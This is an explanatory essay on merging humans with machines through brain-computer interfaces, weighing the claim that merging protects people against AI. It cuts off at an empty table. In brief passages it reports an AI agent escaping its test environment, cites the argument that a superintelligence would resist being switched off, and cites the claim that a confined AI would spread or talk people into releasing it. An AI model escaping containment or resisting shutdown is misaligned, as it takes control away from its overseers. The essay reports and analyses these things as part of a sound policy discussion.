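# Merging Humans with Machines: Catastrophic Risk or Protection Against AI

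## What merging with machines means and what exists today

Merging humans with machines means joining people's brains or bodies to computers so closely that the two think or act as one system. Some technologists recommend it as a way for people to keep their place alongside artificial intelligence (AI) that is more capable than they are. Others consider it one of the worst uses of the technology, because it could open minds to outside control, end the existence of the people it was meant to save, or help create a dictatorship that neither its subjects nor its rivals could ever end. The two camps often mean different things by "merging". The word might cover both someone who talks to a chatbot all day and someone whose brain has been replaced piece by piece with a computer, and an argument that works for one may fail for the other.

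A merger is a lasting connection in which a person and a machine jointly produce thoughts or actions that neither would produce alone. A heart pacemaker does not qualify because, although it lasts for years, it works without any thought or action by the patient. A chess player who checks a move with a computer does not qualify either, because their joint work lasts only a minute or so, until the player closes the program.

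When supporters of a merger talk about AI, they usually mean superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. How dangerous it would be depends largely on alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its designers or users intend. Embodied AI senses and acts through a body, such as a robotic arm or a humanoid robot, so a merger could involve the limbs as well as the brain.

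In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation while the patient stays awake. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to extend human thinking, and the nonbiological share of that thinking to outgrow the biological share. Elon Musk has pursued the idea through Neuralink, which he cofounded in 2016 (Fortune, 2024). In a 2024 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he asked listeners to imagine communicating 10, 100 or 1,000 times faster than normal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that the process had already begun, and its possible forms, he wrote, included electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. By January 2026 he had cofounded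 a company in the field, Merge Labs, in a personal capacity.

### Reading from a brain and writing to one

A brain-computer interface is a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer, in one direction or both. Reading from the brain means recording its activity and decoding it. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, which a nearby electrode detects as changes in voltage. To train the decoding software, the user attempts a series of known movements, such as pushing a cursor to the left, and the software learns which patterns of pulses go with each attempt. It can then estimate the user's intended movement from a new pattern.

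Surgeons place Neuralink's N1 implant in the skull, a robot inserts flexible threads that carry the electrodes, and software turns activity associated with intended movements into commands for a computer (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). The threads go into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement (Faisal, 2026, *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial*). "Mind reading" is a loose name for this, because the decoder recovers attempts to move and nobody has trained it to find the user's memories or opinions.

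Writing to the brain means changing its activity by stimulation, usually with small electrical currents. The current makes nearby neurons fire, and the person may feel a touch, see a spot of light or move more easily, depending on where the electrode is. Stimulation is imprecise because an electrode excites whatever cells are around it, and it is far from being able to put a sentence in someone's mind.

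A connection's bandwidth is the amount of usable information it carries, measured in bits per second. Reading and writing have separate bandwidths, so a device that reads at a fairly high bandwidth may not be able to write at all.

Implants also differ in how they reach the brain. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) distinguishes electrodes that penetrate the cortex (the brain's outer layer), electrodes at its surface, and devices that sit in the brain's veins, and treats stimulation as an exposure in addition to the implant itself. Non-invasive devices stay outside the head and require no surgery, but the skull and scalp weaken and blur the brain's signals.

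### Degrees of merger

The loosest connection is a tool a person picks up, such as a phone or a chatbot. A prosthesis is a closer connection, because it restores a function the body has lost and its user comes to rely on it all day. A two-way link with an AI goes further. It would read from the brain and write to it, and the AI would contribute material of its own. In the next degree, the machine takes over work that part of the brain used to do, so switching it off would remove an ability, or perhaps a part of the person. The last degree is brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Emulation strictly falls outside the definition, because a connection needs two sides and the biological side need no longer exist.

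Cognitive enhancement, which means raising a healthy person's mental abilities by biological or technical means, is independent of this scale. A drug can enhance someone without a machine, while an implant that lets a paralyzed person control a cursor restores an ability most people already have.

Three questions help place a real device on the scale: can its user remove it, does it write as well as read, and who starts the action? Examples of real devices include a phone, a cochlear implant (a hearing device with electrodes in the inner ear), and a speech implant, which picks up a paralyzed person's attempts to speak and voices them through a computer.

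| | Can the user remove it? | Does it write? | Who starts the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Yes, at any moment | No; it works through the eyes and ears | Usually the user, sometimes a notification |
| Cochlear implant | The outer part, yes; the electrodes only by surgery | Yes, to the hearing nerve | Sound in the surroundings |
| Speech implant | The user can disconnect the software; the electrodes need surgery | No | The user, by trying to speak |

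Of the three devices, only the cochlear implant writes to the nervous system, and it does so for as long as it is on. Yet few people would see its wearer as having merged with a machine, apparently because the implant transmits the sounds in the room and adds nothing of its own. So it matters who or what determines what a device writes, as well as whether it writes at all. A phone looks harmless on the first two tests but less so on the third, since an app's designers can prompt many of its user's actions in a day without directly stimulating any neurons.

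The speech implant comes closest to the definition of a merger, although it only reads brain activity. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) describes Casey Harrell, who can move almost no part of his body and speaks through an experimental implant. Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing* covers a system that turns activity in the motor cortex into sound almost instantly. The system lets the man change his tone for questions, emphasize the words he chooses, and even sing. He could not speak intelligibly without the machine, which needs his brain activity to produce speech.

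Many speech decoders also rely on a language model, a program that predicts likely words, to choose between possible readings of a noisy signal. The user starts the sentence and the software helps finish it. This is shared control, in which a person signals an intention and an AI fills in or corrects the action. It is hard to say how much the software can contribute before the sentence is no longer the user's own, and this question already arises with devices that read brain signals but send none back.

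### Implants in people as of December 2026

By Neuralink's count, the number of people with its implant rose from three in February 2025 to 21 in January 2026 and more than 30 on November 25, 2026. Recipients have used the implant to move a cursor, type, play video games and run design software, and one has operated an assistive robotic arm. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, credits the device with getting him work, in a testimonial on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page. Neuralink chose to publish that story, but there is little doubt that the implant lets people control a computer.

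Seven of the recipients had their operations in London between October and December 2025. *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, from NIHR UCLH BRC, the research center that supports the study, reports that each implant has over 1,000 electrodes on threads finer than a human hair. William Muirhead, a neurosurgeon who leads the work at the hospital, notes there that University College London was doing some of the earliest brain-computer interface research in the 1960s, long before the companies now developing these devices existed.

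Two lines of study were active in autumn 2026. The device-control trials enroll people with quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) caused by spinal cord injury or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerve cells that control voluntary muscles. The speech trial enrolls people who have largely lost their speech to ALS, stroke, spinal cord injury or other conditions. Both lines are small; ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which reproduces entries from the US trials registry, lists six participants for *VOICE*, the speech study, and 15 for PRIME, the original device-control study.

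Everyone in PRIME receives the implant and knows it. The study can therefore show that the device works and reveal some of its hazards, but not how much better off participants are than they would be with, say, an eye tracker. It also excludes smokers, people with weakened immune systems, people with a psychiatric disorder and anyone who needs regular MRI scans. These exclusions are medically sensible, but the general public includes many such people, so even a clean safety record would not carry over to it.

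In June 2026, Neuralink's surgeons inserted the implant's threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, and left it intact for the first time in the company's trials. In October, the company reported that decoders pretrained on 50,000 hours of unlabeled brain recordings kept working for weeks without recalibration. People who depend on an implant at home will probably care more about going weeks without recalibration than about speed records.

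The most important recent step came on November 25, when Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, which the company describes as the first pivotal trial in the United States of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study that produces the evidence on safety and effectiveness a regulator needs before it considers letting a company sell a device. LINK will test whether adults with severe paralysis from ALS can control digital devices with the implant, and enrollment is open. Neuralink has not said how many people it will recruit, how long the study will run or, according to Faisal, which hospitals will take part. Silverman stresses that the FDA has approved the trial but not the implant, which remains investigational.

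Synchron, a rival, implants its device without opening the skull. Doctors pass the Stentrode, a mesh tube with electrodes on it, up through the jugular vein and into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. In June 2026 the company was preparing its own pivotal trial, helped by a $200 million funding round, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). On November 12 it paused enrollment in its trial of the second-generation device in the United States, Australia and Canada because of a problem with the lead, the wire that connects the electrodes to electronics elsewhere in the body. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, adds that the company had found no safety problem and that the FDA had not demanded the pause. It also reports that Synchron was cutting staff while expanding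 its engineering team in San Diego.

Ten people received the first-generation Stentrode, and one of them has had it for more than five years. The range of signal frequencies it recorded averaged 233 hertz and held steady over 12 months. UPMC, one of the hospital groups involved in the American study, COMMAND, reported that none of the six patients had a device-related serious event that led to death or lasting disability within a year. This is encouraging, but the study is very small. If the true risk of such an event were 39 percent, six patients in a row would still escape it about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard the study cannot rule out a risk almost that high. This gentler approach also has a drawback, because the electrodes record through the wall of a vein and can only sit where a suitable vein runs. Huxiu doubts that better AI later on can make up for this.

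In June 2026, Paradromics, a company based in Austin, Texas, announced the first implantation in its Connect-One study (Paradromics, 2026). The participant is a Michigan woman who has difficulty speaking because of motor neuron disease. An array of fine electrodes in her brain sends signals to a transceiver in her chest, which transmits them wirelessly to a receiver outside her body. The researchers will follow her for six years. The study aims to restore speech and computer control, but the company says the same platform will eventually power "direct AI interaction", which is closer to the merger that Musk and Altman have in mind.

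The safety evidence for all these designs is limited. Tu finds that cohorts are small and sometimes overlap, that long-term follow-up is incomplete, and that there are few data on devices after surgeons remove them. Published studies also report that participants lost functions they may have come to depend on, so an implant's failure can harm a person even if the brain around it is healthy. Tu does not treat any type of implant as generally safe.

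### Which devices write

Synchron's Stentrode, Paradromics' Connexus and Neuralink's N1, as used in current trials, only read signals from the brain. Their users see or hear the results through a screen or speaker, as anyone else would. But devices that write signals into the nervous system are already part of ordinary medicine. They include the cochlear implant and the devices used for deep brain stimulation, an established treatment for Parkinson's disease in which implanted wires send pulses to the circuits that control movement.

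One recent case combines the two directions. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient with an implant from the German company CorTec. The implant's electrodes stimulate his cortex to help him recover movement, and he has also used it to control a computer by thought. CorTec's chief executive, Frank Desiere, believes this is the first documented case of one implant doing both. The case shows that two-way hardware can work in a person, but it is not a two-way link with an AI, because the stimulation is a therapy for movement and gives the patient no information from a machine.

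The companies' most serious plans to write signals into the nervous system, rather than only read them, are for restoring vision. Neuralink's Blindsight would bypass the eyes and stimulate the visual part of the brain directly, through a chip with 1,680 stimulation channels, according to Neurotech Reports. In 2024 the FDA gave it "breakthrough device" status, which speeds up review but is not approval. Neuralink lists the human trial as upcoming and has so far shown an implant in a blind cat. Science Corp, whose head used to work at Neuralink, raised $400 million in November 2026 to bring an eye chip for restoring sight to the United States. Writing signals may not require entirely different technology from reading them. Engineers at Neuralink described a chip in 2021 that could both record from 1,024 electrodes and stimulate through them.

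All of these implants are for people who are ill or disabled. Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics recruit patients with severe paralysis or loss of speech, for whom regaining the use of a computer may justify brain surgery. A healthy person who can type has far less to gain from the same operation, and none of the three companies' current trials enrolls healthy people who want to be smarter or faster.

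### Links without surgery

A method that doesn't require opening the skull would remove one of the biggest obstacles to healthy people merging with machines in large numbers. Reading brain activity from outside the head now works surprisingly well. Meta trained a system called Brain2Qwerty v2 on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who each typed for 10 hours while a magnetoencephalography scanner recorded their brains' faint magnetic fields. The system decodes the typed sentences directly from the raw signals, and a language model tuned on the brain data helps fill in each sentence using its meaning. But the volunteers were moving their fingers, which a paralyzed patient could not do. The scanners are also usually bulky and need a magnetically shielded room, so this laboratory result is still some distance from a headset.

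Merge Labs has the larger ambition. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the laboratory's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" and announces that OpenAI is joining its seed round, the first stage of outside investment. OpenAI gave no amount, but press reports put the round at $252 million. Altman's cofounders include the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, and they aim for much higher bandwidth by combining biology, devices and AI. The plan involves shared control from the start, because AI would also interpret the user's intent from limited and noisy signals.

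Ultrasound is the most likely physical basis, and Shapiro and Norman are known for their work on it. High-frequency sound waves pass through soft tissue and can track blood flow, which rises and falls with the activity of neurons. Focused pulses can also alter that activity, so ultrasound could in principle both read from the brain and write to it. However, bone distorts the waves, and blood flow typically lags behind the neurons by a second or more. OpenAI announced a research program, but no finished device or date for a human trial.

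Two other companies, Bridge Neurotech and Subsense, are also looking for a link without surgery. Subsense's approach relies on nanoparticles, which are far smaller than a cell and would settle near neurons to relay signals to and from equipment outside the head. A non-surgical link may still be hard to remove. Particles in the brain, or cells that engineers have altered to respond to ultrasound, might stay there long after the user stops wearing a headset, and a surgeon would have no single object to take out.

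## The case for merging and the case against it, premise by premise

People who recommend a merger as protection begin with a forecast about AI and end with a recommendation about human brains, and they seldom write out the steps in between. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. People without augmentation will then lose their influence over what happens.
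3. A merger would preserve that influence.
4. A merger can arrive in time.
5. No safer option exists.

The conclusion is that people should merge with machines, or at least develop the means to do so. All five premises have to hold, so a strong premise cannot make up for a weak one. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument about a 33 percent chance. That would not make the work pointless, since people buy insurance that is much less likely to pay out.

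### What supporters want protection from

Altman's *The Merge* rests on a picture of two species in competition. If both want to be the dominant species and only one can be, he wrote, they will come into conflict, so people should want "one team" whose members all care about one another's well-being. Otherwise humanity might serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands control to a larger one.)

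Altman's essay does not explain why connecting humans to AI would prevent conflict between them. Two countries that want the same territory can avoid war by signing a treaty, so preventing conflict does not always require a merger. Altman's team would be safe because its members care about each other, which depends on their goals, and he gives no reason to think that connecting a brain to an AI would give the AI human goals.

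Axios' *Elon Musk* covers an interview from Neuralink's early years in which Musk called AI an "existential threat". He compared the danger to what happened among primates, when one species became much smarter than the others and pushed them into small corners of the world. He said Neuralink's long-term aim was a symbiosis with AI, which was also meant to stop governments and large corporations from holding a monopoly on intelligence in purely digital form. These two purposes can conflict, because an implant that connects its wearer to a model on a company's servers might help the wearer keep up with AI while making the company more powerful.

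Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, also worries about concentrated power. He wrote his essay *My techno-optimism* in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Fortune (2023) reported. Buterin argued that somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government becomes powerful enough to catch every small group with graphics chips. He argued that people using tools with their hands could not compete with such an AI. He saw brain-computer interfaces as a natural first step, because they could shorten the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds and make getting a computer's help take much less mental effort. Biological improvements to the brain might come later, followed eventually by uploading minds to computers. He thought uploading would make people easier to defend,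 since backing up data is simpler than protecting a body.

The milliseconds figure measures only delay, not how much information gets through, and the human half of the loop would still think at human speed. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin about the essay in 2024 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, said in his introduction that he suspected merging with AI was a "vain hope". Buterin is partly concerned with dignity. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, describes him as wanting a future with superintelligence in which people are more than pets.

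The most detailed plan is in *bci/acc* (short for "accelerating brain-computer interfaces"), a set of slides by the technologist Trent McConaghy. He goes through the alternatives and dismisses most of them in a line. He argues that people won't simply accept AI as the next stage of evolution, because humanity wants a role in the future. Confining the AI would fail because a smart AI will have spread itself over many computers, and even with better confinement, people are gullible enough to let it out. Slowing down won't work because there are "no actual brakes". Rules added to a finished AI fail because users keep finding ways around them. The remaining option is a "competitive substrate", hardware on which human minds could match AI.

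McConaghy doesn't explain why one idea on the slides would fail. The idea is to align an AI while growing it, starting with a system about as smart as a person. Many alignment researchers hope to do something like this.

McConaghy's own plan starts with consumer products. One is silent messaging, in which people send text by thinking it and read the replies as subtitles on their glasses. Another is a camera that gives users a perfect, searchable memory. He reckons that a silicon "co-brain" would have at least 100 times the storage and computing power of a biological brain, but that the narrow connection between the two holds it back. He therefore expects demand to push people toward implants, or toward optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons respond to light. In his view, regulators give 95 percent of their attention to whether a device is safe for one ailment and 5 percent to the risk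 facing all of humanity. He expects the silicon part of the person to outgrow the biological part as the connection improves, until only silicon remains, and he tells the audience that the result is still the same person.

Premise 2 does not require a hostile AI. *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball published in Hyperdimensional, describes a near future in which everyone directs the equivalent of a thousand-person company of AI workers. Ball worries that people will be overwhelmed by the invention and complexity that follow. He thinks augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up, though he admits that nobody knows whether it would be enough.

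### The argument against merging

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. A merger exposes minds to outside control.
2. Competition makes a merger hard to refuse.
3. A merger may end the person or the species.
4. Nobody can undo its failures.

Opponents conclude that a merger is among the riskiest futures open to humanity. Their premises depend less on one another than those of the argument that merging would protect us from AI, because a merger that let outsiders control minds would be dangerous even if everyone remained the same person. Competition and irreversibility make the other harms worse, since a harm that people can neither decline nor reverse could reach everybody and last.

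Supporters themselves supply some of the evidence for these premises. McConaghy takes the danger of outside control seriously. He warns his audience "Not your keys, not your thoughts", adapting a cryptocurrency slogan about people who let an exchange hold their coins, and he wants users to keep their thoughts on computers that no single company runs. He also expects people to be won over largely through competition, as healthy consumers seek the performance that patients with implants already have and "hungry smaller nations" go first if Western governments do not allow it. He presents this as a reason to think the plan will succeed, but it should worry anyone who does not want an implant. Ball hopes that people will be able to opt out for medical, family or religious reasons, but this is what worries him most, because he doubts that market forces alone would make it possible.

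The third premise combines two different losses. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) is about the individual, who might lose their identity by enhancing their brain. The other is the loss of the human species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026) makes that charge most bluntly, calling Altman a "pro-extinctionist".

Truthdig's argument starts from Altman's premise of two species. A superintelligence cannot become a biological human, so people can join it only by becoming digital, which would make them a different species from *Homo sapiens*. On this reading, Altman's proposal for saving humanity from extinction would itself make humanity extinct. As evidence, Truthdig cites a 2016 New Yorker interview in which Altman called uploading brains to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. It also cites his 2018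 arrangement with Nectome, a startup, to digitize his brain after his death.

The charge is strong against uploading and the all-silicon ending of McConaghy's slides, but weak against electrodes. A woman with a speech implant still belongs to our species, and so will any children she has. Truthdig links the two by treating the most extreme version as the one Altman really means. His interviews give some support for this reading, but the forms he names in *The Merge* are electrodes and chatbots.

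Even if everyone had access to uploading, the human species would end only if everyone used it, or if those who refused could not go on living as they were. The extinction argument therefore depends on the premise that people will find it hard to refuse. According to Truthdig, Altman believes that AI and the merged would enslave the people who refuse. But the remark behind this, that "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", was about what he expected in a world with no merge at all. Truthdig makes a better point about access. It doubts that the billionaires who control superintelligence would let most of the world's poor join them, and Altman's essay doesn't explain who would pay for everyone else.

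The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) raises the stranger possibility that people might use the technology to fuse with each other, reducing the number of persons. Its examples are mostly from fiction, such as Greg Egan's story "Closer", in which two lovers swap bodies, map their brains onto each other and end up as a single digital being. Fiction is poor evidence that anyone would do this, but it does expose a gap in Altman's picture of a team, since a sufficiently thorough merger might not have separate members.

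Some forms of merging are harder to reverse than others. A surgeon can take out an implant, but a user whose brain has come to depend on it may be unable to function as they did before. In Truthdig's worst case, autocratic rulers torture a digitized person forever, which is conceivable because software does not age and the rulers might be software too. Even without uploading, a merger that helped create a lasting dictatorship would be irreversible for people who never had an implant.

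### What a merger is riskier than

Whether a merger is "among the riskiest futures" depends on what it is compared with. Opponents usually compare it with autonomous AI without a merger, a halt to AI, or slow enhancement of human abilities.

A merger would not remove autonomous AI from the world. Unless somebody also limits AI, the choice is between autonomous AI alone and autonomous AI alongside merged people. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 9 percent and that a merger would cut it by a third, to 6 percent. The merger would then make the world safer only if it added less than 3 percentage points of new risk. Someone who put the initial risk at 50 percent could, with the same one-third reduction, accept almost 17 points of new risk. Two people might therefore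 agree on everything about implants and still disagree about merging, because one of them puts the risk from AI higher.

If governments instead agreed to halt AI development, for instance by capping the computation that anyone may use to train a single neural network, and the halt held, there would be no superintelligence for a merger to protect people from. Almost any danger it added would then count against merging. But a halt has dangers of its own. Buterin fears that an organization powerful enough to control AI could become a Big Brother that nobody can escape. Opponents of merging have a similar fear about brain implants.

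Slow enhancement, mainly through biology, would let people stop and check the results between steps. It would also take longer than implants, probably much longer, so it can only compete with a merger if something else slows AI development in the meantime.

### Whether superintelligence is inevitable

In 2017 Altman wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped", because scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. His view had changed little by 2023. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop* covers a blog post in which he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all senior figures at OpenAI, treated AI that surpasses humans as unavoidable. They thought it conceivable that AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years.

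On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman took a different position, writing that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. They asked every leading laboratory to make the same commitment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want the laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

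This falls short of a reversal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The older essay was not entirely fatalistic either, since it ended with a call for worldwide coordination. But it makes no sense to offer never to build something while believing that it will arrive whatever anyone does. Altman now treats what level AI reaches, and when, as something people can choose.

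They may still choose badly. The proposal does not state where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories keep to it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause came at "a real competitive cost". This shows that a leading company can stop for a while, but it would not want to stop for long and fall behind rivals that carry on.

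Ball objects that hard limits would be difficult to enforce. Because software costs nothing to copy, governments would have to be ready to use force anywhere in the world to control it, or else put every AI data center under a global institution. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban that has to reach every small group with its own chips, but less so for an agreement among the few companies that can afford to train the largest models today, which might delay superintelligence by years. Premise 1 looks likely if it means that someone will build superintelligence eventually. It is much less certain if it means soon and without limits, which is the version that makes a merger urgent.

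Under the OpenAI proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow, which gives merging a role it did not have in 2017. Enhanced people would not need to win a race against AI, because each real gain in their abilities would permit somewhat more capable machines. The rule would also give AI companies a commercial interest in showing that enhancement works. Altman has a stake in both AI and enhancement, as head of OpenAI and a cofounder of Merge Labs. OpenAI's favored measure, perplexity, scores how well a model predicts text. It could rank models, but it is hard to see how anyone would use it to decide that people had become more capable.

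### Whether there is a safer option

One objection to the protective argument is that if people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, they have made a mistake in designing it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have given it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he argues that people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. A superintelligent machine would pursue even a slightly wrong objective, and would try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could not achieve the objective while off. Russell proposes replacing the standard model.

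Russell and Musk agree about much of the problem. Both compare people's future position with that of other apes, and Russell remarks that chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. But Musk's solution is to change people, while Russell wants to change the machine's objective.

Russell's approach was still a research program when he wrote, and he was open about how much work it needed. He described the risks as "neither minimal nor insuperable". So it would be wrong to claim that a safer option is already available. But premise 5 is a strong claim, and supporters have not shown that redesigning or limiting AI must fail. McConaghy's slides come closest to surveying the options, though their one-line dismissal does little to establish this.

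Supporters could make the weaker claim that no safer option will be ready in time, but the merger is not ready either. Even with a merger, someone still has to decide what objectives the linked AI should have. For the threat that Ball describes, there may also be a much simpler remedy. He points out that writing profoundly changed human thinking without being attached to the body, and he allows that a breakthrough in user interface design might be all that people need.

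### Whether a merger can arrive in time

The timing premise compares two rates of progress, one of which has a published measurement. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

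If a company needs five years to get from today's trials to an approved device, AI time horizons would double about 16.7 times in that period, at one doubling every 3.6 months. They would grow roughly 100,000-fold, from 27 hours to about 2.8 million hours, or 1,400 years of full-time work for one person.

This calculation extrapolates a trend and is not a forecast. The five years are also an assumption, and probably an optimistic one. Neuralink's pivotal trial has only just begun to enroll, and approval for people with ALS would not extend to healthy people, let alone to a device that writes to the brain. In his Axios interview, Musk said symbiosis was "probably on the order of a decade" away.

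There are good reasons to distrust so many doublings in a row:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples are not equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The 17 doublings may therefore be very unequal steps.
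- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. That sounds reassuring, but over five years a change of 10 percent either way would put the multiplier anywhere between about 36,000 and 375,000. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3, which matters less, since it shifts the trend by only about four months.
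- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's trend with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing.

Naam's objection is the most damaging of these because it concerns the kind of work that would displace people. Even so, the timing argument still faces some difficulty. If horizons in real work doubled every 7.2 months, half as often as METR's, they would double about eight times in five years, growing by a factor of more than 300. The trend could also underestimate the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and that a naive extrapolation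 gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That would be too soon for any implant now in trials to matter.

Supporters have two replies. One is that AI may slow down, either because progress stalls or because laboratories adopt limits like those Altman and Brockman propose. This is possible, and it would give both a merger and Russell's program more time, but much of people's safety in those years would come from the limits.

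The other reply is that AI may speed up neurotechnology. It could plausibly help with decoding, which is largely a software problem, and with designing electrodes and choosing experiments. It would have more trouble speeding up the parts that depend on human bodies. Paradromics' six-year follow-up is an example, because a better AI cannot make scar tissue form faster. Even if AI halved the five-year path, the remaining 30 months would contain about eight of METR's doublings. An AI that could transform brain science in a few years would also be very capable already, and people would have to trust it to design the devices meant to protect them from it.

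A supporter might answer that long preparation is a reason to start early. Russell makes this point about AI risk in general, arguing that if an asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to prepare. This is a fair argument for funding research on brain interfaces now, but that research might still not finish first, and the argument supports early work on alignment just as well.

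A merger looks much more likely to arrive in time if it does not need surgery. Ball suspects that non-invasive devices may be enough, and consumer electronics can reach the shops without years of trials in patients. Altman already counted phones and social media feeds as part of the merge in 2017, and Musk called the phone a "tertiary layer" of the mind. On that definition, premise 4 is true today. But "merger" has to mean the same thing in every premise, so anyone who counts a phone or headset as a merger for premise 4 also has to show, for premise 3, that it would let its user keep up with a superintelligence.

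## Whether a faster link would let people keep up with AI

Musk thinks a merger would preserve people's influence (premise 3) because he believes people think faster than they can communicate. They take in a great deal through their eyes but can send information out only through the voice or the fingers. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes and then disputes his remark that "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow."

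If Musk is right, an implant that reads intentions directly would let people use an ability they already have. This would protect them only if the brain has much more to send than the hands can convey, and if sending it keeps people useful as AI keeps improving.

### Measuring a link

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who picks one of 1,024 equally likely targets conveys 10 bits, because it takes ten such questions to narrow 1,024 possibilities down to one. Researchers usually score cursor implants by their achieved bit rate:

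achieved bit rate = log2(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ time in seconds

N is the number of targets on the screen. The formula makes most sense for an on-screen keyboard. One key deletes, which leaves N − 1 for symbols. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one because the user has to delete the error.

Neuralink uses a game called Webgrid, in which one square of a grid lights up and the user has to click it. On a grid of 35 by 35 squares, which has 1,225 targets, each correct selection counts for log2(1,224), or about 10.26 bits, and each wrong one subtracts the same amount. A user who makes 47 more correct selections than wrong ones in 60 seconds scores 10.26 × 47 ÷ 60, or about 8 bits per second. The same result on a 30 by 30 grid would score 7.7. The score is proportional to the margin of correct over wrong selections, but doubling the number of targets adds only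 about one bit per selection.

The bit rate measured for a hand using a mouse depends on the scoring method. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports about 5 to 6 bits per second for an ordinary mouse, using a measure based on the distance and size of the targets. Neuralink puts mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second. A difference of a few bits per second between two systems may therefore come from the scoring.

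### What implants have achieved

ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a table kept by fans of the company, lists the best scores, in bits per second, for six of the first 19 people with the implant. The scores range from 4.93 to 10.39. Nick Wray, who has ALS, has the highest. Jake Schneider, who also has ALS, reached 10.08, and Noland Arbaugh reached 9.51. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Wray passed 10 within his first week.

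The best users have matched an able-bodied person using a mouse, a remarkable result for people who cannot use their hands. But these are personal bests, and the other 13 people have no listed score, so the typical user may well be slower. The best score at Neuralink is 17.1, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. That is about 100 net correct selections a minute, far above any implant user's score in the table, so presumably somebody set it by hand.

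Speech implants are harder to put on the same scale. The table below compares four results. *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Willett and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Stanford University with a woman who has ALS. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card and colleagues, 2025) covers Casey Harrell's nearly two years of use at home. The typing result comes from BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals, and is summarized by the technology website Live in the Future.

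| Task | Speed | Vocabulary or targets | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
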